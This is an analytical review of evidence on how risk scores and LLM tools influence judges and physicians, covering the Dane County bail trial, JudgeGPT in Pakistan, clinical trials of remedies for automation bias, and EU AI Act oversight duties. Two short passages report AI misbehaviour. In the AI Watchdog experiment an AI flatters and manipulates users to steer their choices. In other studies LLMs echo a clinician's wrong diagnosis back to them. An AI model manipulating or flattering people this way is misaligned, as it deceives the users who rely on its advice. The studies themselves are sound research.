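Field evidence doesn't show that risk scores have a strong effect in court, although in experiments a meaningless number can change a judge's ruling. In the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, showing the score raised agreement with the tool's recommendation by about six percentage points. That trial tested a simple scoring tool, almost entirely on one official. Nobody has yet shown whether tools that write text change who wins.

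### Numbers that should not matter

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) asked American federal magistrate judges to read a description of an injury case and say how much compensation they would award. Some of the judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The injuries were so severe that the request had no merit, and nearly all of these judges rejected it. Yet the judges who ruled on the request awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who hadn't seen it.

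Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) tested whether an obviously random number would affect sentencing. German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and rolled a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a total of three or nine. Those who rolled a nine chose an average sentence of about eight months, and those who rolled a three chose about five.

Real sentences also show some evidence of anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues, which found effects consistent with anchoring in cases where officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence. A miscalculated recommendation resembles a faulty risk score more than a dice roll does, because the judge has reason to trust it.

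These studies are good evidence that legal training doesn't protect against anchoring, but they don't reliably show how much a risk score changes bail rulings. Participants had to choose an amount or a length of time, which an initial number can easily shift, whereas an official deciding bail chooses mainly between releasing someone without payment and demanding money. Officials also hear other advice, and a risk score may have little effect on a judge who already follows another recommendation. In a 1975 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

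### How the Dane County trial worked

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk assessment instrument that the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to score their risk of missing court and their risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags people with a higher risk of committing a violent crime. A second formula combines these results with local policies and recommends conditions of release.

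Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In that county, court officials called commissioners hold the first hearing after an arrest and choose mainly between a signature bond, which releases people on a promise to return, and cash bail, which releases them only if they deposit money. Staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the commissioner a printout only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, which made the two groups of cases similar. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) confirmed this similarity in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*.

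The conditions seemed likely to encourage deference. Each hearing took three to seven minutes, and a commissioner often dealt with 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). Both lawyers also received the printout. The commissioner often asked them to explain any disagreement with it, and if nobody mentioned the printout, a staff member usually did.

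### How often the score changed a bail decision

The best-known results come from 1,891 cases in the trial's first year. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. The counts that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) published in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* give a different picture:

| Tool's recommendation | Decision matched it, printout withheld | Decision matched it, printout shown |
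|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

The commissioner's decisions agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time when the commissioner had not seen it. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10). So seeing the recommendation influenced decisions, but most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

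This effect does not show up in the total number of releases. Commissioners issued 705 signature bonds with the printout and 705 without it. They became a little more lenient when the tool recommended release and a little stricter when it recommended cash bail, and the two changes cancelled out. Imai and colleagues looked at the overall mix of decisions, which is why they could report that the PSA had little effect on average.

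The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covered all 30 months and found modest but statistically significant changes. For example, among people with a new-crime score of 5, which indicates high risk, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when he didn't. Most of the difference was accounted for by more cash bail of $500 or less. A change of 13 percentage points matters a good deal to the people in that group, even if the average effect across all cases is small.

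The switch rate is harder to estimate. If every change was towards the tool, the printout changed about 6% of decisions in the first year. But it may also have led the commissioner away from the tool in some cases. The totals are compatible with a switch rate of up to about 55%, though a rate near that seems very unlikely.

Greiner and colleagues also found that the types and amounts of bail varied less when the commissioner had the printout. This change was strong and statistically significant. It could mean that he treated similar people more alike, or that he paid less attention to differences between them.

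### Why the error rate stayed the same

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, and demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The printout did not significantly change the rate of either. Judges may still have followed the risk scores in some cases. If the scores led them to correct six mistakes and make six new ones, the error rate would stay the same even though 12 people received a different ruling.

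The researchers could measure the change in errors even though nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. They used the fact that

wrongly given cash bail = everyone who would behave well − those of them given a signature bond.

With random assignment, about the same share of people in each group would behave well, so that share cancels out when the groups are compared. The calculation can then use only people with signature bonds, whose behaviour is known.

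Imai and colleagues' counts illustrate this for new crimes. Without the printout, 211 of the 943 people received a signature bond and then had a new offence recorded, while 494 received one and had no new offence recorded. With the printout, the corresponding figures were 202 and 503 out of 948. The error rate was therefore about 1.7 percentage points lower with the printout, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

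Rates of new crime and missed court dates are even weaker evidence of whether the printout influenced judges. In the final report, 28% of people in the printout group had a new offence, against 27% in the other group. Danser and colleagues think the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County. They also estimate that the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, the printout could have changed a large share of bail decisions with hardly any effect on crime. The finding that it didn't change the average number of days people spent in jail before trial is more reassuring, because jail directly harms the defendant.

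The commissioner also had good reason to depart from the tool. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while he required it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool every time would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because cash bail would have been required of too many people who posed no problem.

### One commissioner made most of the decisions

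Accounts of the trial differ on how many judges took part. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write of "judges", while Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same judge deciding with and without the recommendations. Greiner and colleagues, who observed hearings, report that Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted "the overwhelming majority" of them. At least one other commissioner, Brian Asmus, held such hearings during the trial period. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, he decided bail in May 2018 for a man with several misdemeanour charges and one missed court date. Asmus called it a "close call" and followed the tool's recommendation to release the man.

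The 1,891 cases therefore give a fairly precise estimate of the effect on Hanson, but reveal almost nothing about how much judges differ. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate several judges with different biases and examine how those biases alter the estimated effect. A simulation can show that the choice of judge might matter, but measuring the size of that effect requires a trial with many judges.

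By his own account, Hanson looked first at the score for missing court and the past absences that contributed to it, then at whether the person had another case pending. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence. Agreement with the recommendation is therefore a rough measure of how the printout influenced him. Some of that influence may have come from the criminal history printed with the scores, which could have affected him even without an algorithm.

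He told the researchers that he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If those guesses affected his rulings, the trial underestimates the full effect of having the tool, because it misses part of the habituation effect that Wang and Baiocchi describe.

Hanson believed that the PSA had improved his decisions and said he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on outcomes such as missed court dates and new crimes. The final report found no such effect. Hanson seems to have described his experience honestly, yet his account did not match the finding, which is a reason for caution when a court relies on a judge's own account of a score's role, as in *Loomis*.

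### Overrides in Virginia and elsewhere

Virginia introduced a risk assessment instrument for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence faded over time. This is evidence against the fear that judges defer more as they get used to a tool. It is less clear why the influence faded, but judges may have found the recommendations unhelpful or stopped looking at them.

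Age, marital status and employment predicted when judges were more lenient than the tool recommended, while Black offenders received longer sentences than its recommendations implied. In a simulation, following every recommendation would have achieved roughly what the legislature wanted, with shorter sentences, fewer people sent to prison and slightly more reoffending. The judges' independence would reassure someone worried mainly about automation bias, but it also weakened a reform meant to reduce imprisonment, and some of it may have reflected racial bias.

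Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) found that some of the 62 judges in their sample did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address was not a good predictor of misconduct. Both groups used information beyond the score, with different results. A high override rate therefore shows that judges are willing to disagree with a tool, but not whether defendants benefit.

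In *Code is law*, Christoph Engel, Lorenz Linhardt and Marcel Schubert (2025) examined COMPAS, the instrument in *Loomis*. They found that its predictions favour jail over release, so a judge who follows them also adopts the tool's balance between the interests of defendants and those of future victims. Their argument depends on judges acting on the predictions, but they analysed the predictions themselves and did not compare rulings made with and without the tool. The study is therefore better evidence of the effects deference would have than of how often judges defer.

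### What the finding of modest effects rests on

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic aids have had "at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions". Besides the studies from Dane County and Virginia, they cite a laboratory experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. They also cite Jodi Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 review of 22 observational studies, in which the use of risk assessment instruments was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63).

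Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call that reduction small, but an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%. The better reason to discount it is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Many such studies compare a court before and after it adopts a tool, and courts often change other things at the same time. Around the time Dane County introduced the PSA, it shortened the wait for a first hearing and began texting people reminders of court dates. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the effects of those changes could have looked like effects of the PSA.

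The review therefore relies heavily on a single randomised trial, which itself relies heavily on one commissioner. Most of the other evidence is also American. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose studies through targeted searches and their own knowledge of the field, and they acknowledge that this may have affected which ones they included.

Their statement that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" is too strong. In Dane County, showing a recommendation for cash bail made the commissioner more likely to require it, and the tool recommended cash bail too often. Some of the extra cash bail decisions may well have resulted from over-reliance, even though the overall error rate did not rise.

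The tools in these studies are also fairly basic. Most add up a few weighted facts, such as age and past convictions. Researchers often measure their accuracy by how often a person who misbehaved has a higher score than one who didn't. A systematic review of six pretrial instruments, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found rates of 64% to 73%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A judge who gives such a score only a little weight may be responding sensibly.

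Better predictions might justify giving algorithms more influence. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a more advanced algorithm on past bail cases and found that judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. In their simulations, following the algorithm could reduce crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These estimates depend on courts following the algorithm, but judges might override it as often as they override older tools.

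### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Judges can use an LLM for much more than predicting risk, including finding precedents and drafting the ruling. The largest experiment on this took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 district courts to three groups. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT, which combined a GPT-4 model with a search of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. (It has no connection with the paper of the same name by Ferrari and colleagues.) The groups were:

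- 1,197 judges who received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work
- 180 judges who received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law
- 182 judges who took the general course but did not receive JudgeGPT

Judges who received the specific training sent about 212 more prompts than judges without the tool, while those who took the general course sent only about 25 more.

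Courts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. In the median district, about a fifth of the judges were trained in the first wave, in March 2024. The estimates imply that this district resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no trained judges, an increase of 6.3% over the average. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, a result that Mehmood and colleagues consider only suggestive.

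The increase in resolved cases seems surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each of them must have resolved about 30% more cases. But trained judges sent only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, or about one for every five cases, since an average judge decides about 1,000 cases in that time. That could save enough time if judges reused the results, for example as templates, but the paper doesn't show that they did.

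For the caseload result, Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with larger and smaller shares of judges from the first wave. They couldn't compare the three groups directly because the court records ended in 2024, before the group without JudgeGPT took its course in early 2025. The district comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training.

Mehmood and colleagues do not report whether JudgeGPT changed who won. Appeal rates are a poor substitute, because a party who loses wrongly may be unable to afford an appeal or may find a well-written judgment convincing. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but it may take several years for enough of them to accumulate. The researchers found little change in gender or religious bias in the language of opinions, but a judgment can use neutral language and still favour the wrong side.

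There are signs that judges used AI to write their opinions. Compared with the group without JudgeGPT, the share of text that a detection program classified as AI-generated was about 9 percentage points higher among judges given JudgeGPT and specific training, and about 28 points higher among those given JudgeGPT and the general course. But the experiment included only 191 judges, and a joint test could not rule out that access had no effect. In the group without JudgeGPT, the program classified about 15% of the text as AI-generated, and 55% of the judges said they often used generative AI. The experiment therefore compared judges who had a specialised assistant with judges many of whom often used other chatbots, so it may understate how much LLMs in general affect judicial writing.

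The chat logs are the best evidence of how judges used the tool. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked JudgeGPT to write or edit something after they seemed to have settled the conclusion. In another fifth, they delegated substantive work, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with little guidance. The specific training shifted use towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions, whose answers take more work to check.

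Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. The logs support this for most prompts, but judges delegated in a fifth of them, which is a substantial share. If trained judges delegated at that rate, each did so about once a week over 40 weeks. The logs also don't record what a judge did with the answer. She might ask for a complete order after making up her mind, or ask a simple question about inheritance law and change her ruling because of the reply.

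Researchers could also use the same random assignment to check whether claimants win more often before judges who have JudgeGPT. That would reveal an overall shift toward one side, but not changes that cancel out. An experiment with written cases could help detect those. All the judges would read the same file, with a draft judgment for either the claimant or the defendant, chosen at random. The difference between the two groups in how often the claimant won would show how strongly the draft affected the result.

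### Why judges and clinicians may respond differently

Physicians in experiments seem to follow software more readily than Hanson did. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians switched to the LLM's answer in 58% of the decisions in which only the physician or only the LLM was right at first. Without the printout, Hanson and the other commissioners disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 30% of cases, and showing them the printout reduced that disagreement by about a fifth. The comparison is rough because the one-fifth reduction in Dane County is a net change, which may combine switches toward and away from the PSA's recommendation.

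Differences in the output may explain part of the gap. Chanda's physicians saw a direct answer, with sources, to the question they had to decide. Hanson mostly looked at scores for two risks, and he distrusted the recommendation that came with them. A complete draft judgment is more like a suggested diagnosis than a risk score, so the evidence from Dane County and Virginia is a weak basis for predicting that judges will be equally independent when an LLM drafts their rulings.

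Lack of time probably doesn't explain it. The physicians in the Qazi trial had about 12 minutes per case, while Hanson had three to seven minutes per hearing and still departed from the tool in about a quarter of the cases where he saw its recommendation. A busy official can save time by following software, but also by relying on his own routine or on the people in front of him. When the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, Hanson ordinarily ordered one. Time pressure may increase reliance on advice in general without increasing reliance on the algorithm.

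Judges also face different scrutiny from physicians. In Dane County, lawyers for both sides could challenge the score in open court, whereas a physician may consult a chatbot alone. When the commissioner there saw the printout, he departed from 48% of recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of those for release on a signature bond. If he had mainly feared blame for mistaken releases, he should have departed more often from the recommendations to release. This is evidence against the blame theory in one county, though an official who had just faced public anger over a release might behave differently.

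The two fields also measure deference differently. Clinical researchers can usually identify the cases in which the software was wrong. The Dane County researchers couldn't do this for people given cash bail, and most of their results are averages that include many cases in which the commissioner and the tool would have agreed anyway. Judges may therefore look more independent than physicians partly because nobody can identify the cases in which following the tool was a mistake. In sentencing, where there may be no correct answer, researchers can still measure how much a score changes the sentence, as Englich and colleagues did with dice rolls.

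## Whether design, explanation or training keeps judgement independent

The physicians who followed wrong output in trials might have caught more of the errors with a different screen design, order of work or training. If such changes made deference rare, lawmakers would have better grounds for rules that depend on who formally decides or on whether a recommendation comes with reasons. Some remedies seem to reduce over-reliance, but nobody has shown that any of them keeps a professional's judgement independent of a useful tool.

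### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act addresses the problem directly, but only for high-risk systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
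- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system

Article 14 has a much stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The article doesn't require a second person to check a risk score or a draft judgment.

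Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. They also point out a mismatch between who has the duty and who can prevent the bias. Article 14 binds the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls workload, staffing and much of the training. Even a well-designed warning can fail if a hospital gives a physician two minutes per scan.

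Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this plausibly obliges deployers to deal with automation bias too, as far as they control its causes. A hospital could reply that Article 26(2) doesn't mention the bias, although the legislature named it in another article.

It is also unclear how much a provider must do. Laux and Ruschemeier think it isn't enough to add a sentence to the manual saying that users tend to over-rely on software, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a provider can't know whether a warning is effective without checking. But checking is hard, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely proves bias. They suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in records such as time stamps. This might expose an official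 who approved forty refusals at nine seconds each, but not a judge who thought for twenty minutes and still gave a poor score too much weight. In court there is also often no independent right answer to compare the ruling with.

The duty could also lead to too little reliance on AI, because Article 14 mentions only excessive reliance and a provider may find it safest to make users doubt everything. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislature may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the content of the duty would depend on which remedies work.

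### Writing down a view before seeing the output

A physician who has to record a diagnosis before seeing the software's must examine the case first. She also leaves evidence of what she thought without the tool, which the judge in *Loomis* couldn't provide.

A doctor who makes her own estimate before seeing an AI tool's can still change her mind afterwards. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners estimated patients' cancer risk and then saw a figure from an AI tool. On average they moved 54% of the way towards the tool's figure, whereas people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. If the tool was good, much of this movement may have been sensible, but making an estimate first didn't stop the tool from influencing the doctors.

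*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared consulting an AI before and after making a diagnosis. Seventy American physicians diagnosed up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis from the start. Others first answered using conventional sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and finally kept or revised those answers. The AI also compared its analysis with theirs and criticised both.

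Physicians who saw the AI's advice before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the advice first did significantly better, by 8.9%. Among those who answered first, scores on those questions rose after the AI's advice in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The trial didn't separate right advice from wrong, so it can't show whether answering first reduced over-reliance, but it suggests that answering first may reduce the benefit of a good tool.

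Part of the reason may be that the AI had seen the physicians' answers. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently, but its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When the AI hadn't seen a physician's answers, its list included all three diagnoses from the other group in 3% of cases.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's reasoning affects the diagnoses LLMs suggest, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 model configurations. Adding reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis made the models less likely to list that diagnosis, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Telling the model that the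 clinician was uncertain also helped.

The physician risks false confirmation. Suppose she wrongly suspects a strained muscle, includes that in her question, and the LLM puts a strained muscle at the top of its list. She may take this as a second opinion when it is partly her own opinion repeated. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when they matched the psychologists' own judgement. The physician would therefore be especially likely to accept an answer that repeats her mistake.

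A developer can prevent the software from echoing the physician by having it produce and store its analysis before it receives her view. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes recording both views separately in this way, but only as a hypothesis. Even if this worked, it would keep the software's analysis independent of the physician's view without protecting her judgement from the software's influence.

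### Making people stop and think

Designers can also interrupt the habit of agreeing with AI by adding a "cognitive forcing function", such as a checklist, a delay or a request to rule out an alternative. These steps are meant to make people analyse decisions they might otherwise make by rule of thumb. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom assess each AI recommendation and instead form a general view of whether the AI is any good. A forced pause is meant to make them consider the individual case.

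The researchers tested this with 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one of them also saw a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Three other groups each had a different forcing step, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. A sixth group worked without AI.

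The forcing steps significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The experiment is good evidence that the way a tool presents its output affects how much people rely on it, although choosing a substitute for rice is very different from diagnosing a patient.

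A newer experiment found no added benefit from making people write a response to a warning. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people chatted with an AI that used manipulative techniques, such as flattery, to steer their choices. Participants with no protection followed its steering in 71.7% of decisions. The figure was 53.7% for those who got a warning from a separate program at the relevant moment. For those who also had to write a response to the warning, it was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other figure. Each group had about 30 people, so the experiment can't show that writing a response made the warning less effective.

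The plain warning changed what people did without making them measurably more aware of the manipulation. Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, which may not be the same as preventing it. A provider could satisfy an auditor with a questionnaire showing that staff know about the bias, even if they still follow wrong output. It could also have an effective design but no evidence that the design makes staff more aware.

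Extra steps can also encourage people to accept the tool's advice. *SimClinician* (2025) describes a simulated workspace for psychologists in which accepting the AI's recommendation takes one click, while overriding it requires a short attestation. The attestation is meant to discourage impulsive changes, but it could also increase over-reliance, because a tired psychologist can save herself work by agreeing. Asking for a reason in either case would at least remove that incentive.

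### A traffic light on ChatGPT's advice

The best recent test of a remedy with physicians is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from Pakistan. Seventy-two physicians assessed six written cases and could choose to consult prepared recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All the physicians had training in using LLMs, and the trial's registration required at least ten hours of it.

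Half of them saw only the recommendations. The others saw two additional cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes
- a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1)

The light was red if that average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group a physician was in. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

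This is encouraging, because the cues helped physicians who already had training. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points in those cases. But the abstract doesn't give separate results for right and wrong recommendations, so the cues may have made physicians reject bad advice, use good advice more confidently, or spend longer on each case.

The cues also may not have made anyone more independent, since a red light is itself automated output. A physician who drops a recommendation because three LLMs doubt it may have reached the right answer by deferring to a different machine. This works as long as those LLMs don't tend to make the same errors as the model that gave the advice. But GPT-5.1 helped to rate advice from its own family of models, and errors that researchers insert on purpose may be easier for other LLMs to spot than errors LLMs tend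 to make themselves.

The value of such a light depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half the advice is wrong, 89% of red lights mark wrong advice. If a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, the light turns red for 40 wrong recommendations and 95 right ones, so only 30% of red lights mark wrong advice. A physician who obeyed every red light would discard more than two right recommendations for every wrong one. If she noticed how often it was mistaken, she might start to ignore it. Hospitals call this alert fatigue, and a single 75-minute session with six cases can't show how quickly it would set in.

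### Whether explanations expose a bad model

Explanations should help if they let a clinician see that the software has relied on the wrong facts. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) by asking 457 American clinicians to judge why patients in written cases had acute respiratory failure. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example to diagnose pneumonia because a patient was old. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, so a clinician could in principle notice that it had relied on the wrong parts.

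| AI output | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The difference of about two points in the second row could easily be due to chance. Clinicians had the evidence of bias on the screen but mostly didn't use it. The highlighting may have been hard to interpret, so a clearer explanation could do better. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which full explanations reduced over-reliance more than partial ones.

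An explanation can make a person's judgement less independent. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people read the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues gave up right answers far more often when they thought a source supported the LLM. These findings weaken the assumption behind the FDA's review criterion, that a physician who can examine the basis for a recommendation won't rely primarily on it.

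*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises existing designs, including forced reflection, for explaining only the machine's own decision. A program that lists five reasons to diagnose a clot in the lung does not help the physician judge how well a strained muscle would explain the symptoms. The alternative is to show evidence for and against each diagnosis she is considering. Everett's system did something similar by giving a critique of both its own assessment and the physician's. But the trial had no group that used the same AI without the critique, so its results don't show how much the critique contributed.

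### Training and experience

Training is the easiest remedy to prescribe, but the evidence that it prevents over-reliance is weak. Physicians with 20 hours of instruction were still misled in the Qazi trial. In the JudgeGPT experiment, training changed what judges asked the tool to do, but the experiment didn't test whether they noticed wrong answers. In *AI Watchdog*, a briefing before the chat reduced compliance to about 60%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no protection. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which interventions at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching people about bias beforehand.

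A useful trial would randomly assign physicians to training, to the coloured lights, to both or to neither, and give all of them the same mix of right and wrong advice. Neither Pakistani trial of wrong advice had an untrained group.

Experience offers some protection, though it may take many years to develop. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong, hardly better than beginners. Only the most experienced group did much better. Confidence is a poor guide to who needs help. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were confident when working alone relied less on the tool, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more. In Everett's trial, almost all the physicians said the AI's recommendations had increased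 their confidence.

### The price of more independence

Extra time is the easiest drawback to measure. Everett's physicians took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when they answered first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Excluding six participants in the answer-first group who hadn't followed the procedure raised that group's average to 723 seconds and made the 92-second difference significant. An extra minute and a half is tolerable for a difficult diagnosis. In a Dane County bail hearing of three to seven minutes, it would take up between a fifth and half of the time, although a simpler decision might need less extra time.

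*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load, lower trust and reduce performance. Lower trust is desirable only if people trust the tool more than they should. Physicians in several LLM trials rejected a lot of correct advice, so a remedy that makes them more sceptical of all advice could easily do harm.

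The earlier example of a physician who is right in 700 of 1,000 cases alone illustrates the size of this risk. She adopts 65% of the tool's helpful corrections and gives in to 35% of its mistaken ones. If a remedy halves both percentages, she loses half the benefit of a tool with a 5% error rate:

| Tool's error rate | Net gain with no remedy | Remedy halves mistaken switches only | Remedy halves all switches |
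|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +173 | +179 | +86 |
| 50% | −25 | +36 | −12 |

With the accurate tool, the ideal remedy produces only six more correct diagnoses, while the indiscriminate one produces 87 fewer. Both remedies help with the poor tool. Researchers who plant errors in half their cases are therefore testing remedies where scepticism is most useful, and hospitals should be careful about applying the results to a tool that is nearly always right.

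### Whether any remedy makes influence immaterial

The evidence separates the remedies only roughly, because few researchers report right and wrong advice separately:

| Remedy | Effect on following wrong output | Effect on following right output |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a view first | Less among lay participants; not separately tested by Everett | Possibly less |
| Other forced reflection | Less in one lay experiment, no added benefit in another | Unclear |
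| Accuracy cues and coloured lights | Probably less | Not reported |
| Explanations | Little or no reduction | Perhaps slightly more |
| Training | Unknown | Unknown |

Accuracy cues are the most promising way to reduce over-reliance among physicians. Recording a view before seeing the advice seems more likely to reduce every kind of influence, and its main advantage is making the remaining influence visible. No comparable trial has tested these remedies on judges.

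None of these remedies would justify a provider in calling a useful tool's influence immaterial. In Chanda's study, a perfect remedy would have prevented the 17 switches to a wrong answer and kept the 110 switches to a right one. The LLM would still have changed the outcome of about 15% of decisions, which is influence on any ordinary reading of recital 53. A remedy that also prevented the switches to a right answer would leave little reason to buy the tool.

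Article 14 of the Act covers only high-risk systems, so the law doesn't require protection against automation bias in a tool that qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption. If a provider could get the exemption by adding a good warning screen, it would no longer have to keep the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers who claim the exemption to address the Article 14 duty on automation bias in their self-assessment. This would make providers consider how people might over-rely on a search or sorting tool, but it wouldn't prove that the tool had little effect on the decision.

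Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a score can count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties and the staff know about automation bias. For example, a bank's employees could understand a credit score, be free to override it, and still refuse almost everyone who scored badly.

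## Whether to judge a tool by its purpose or its measured effect

No screen design or training course eliminates a useful tool's influence, so lawmakers have to decide how much that influence should count. The EU classifies a tool before it goes on sale, based on the provider's stated purpose. But the tool's influence appears only once judges or physicians use it, and may change as they get used to it.

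### The case for purpose

A company can compare its plans with the Article 6(3) conditions and know its duties before it writes any code. If a tool's risk class depended on its measured influence, the company would have to build the tool, find courts willing to use it and wait for results before it knew which rules it should have followed during development.

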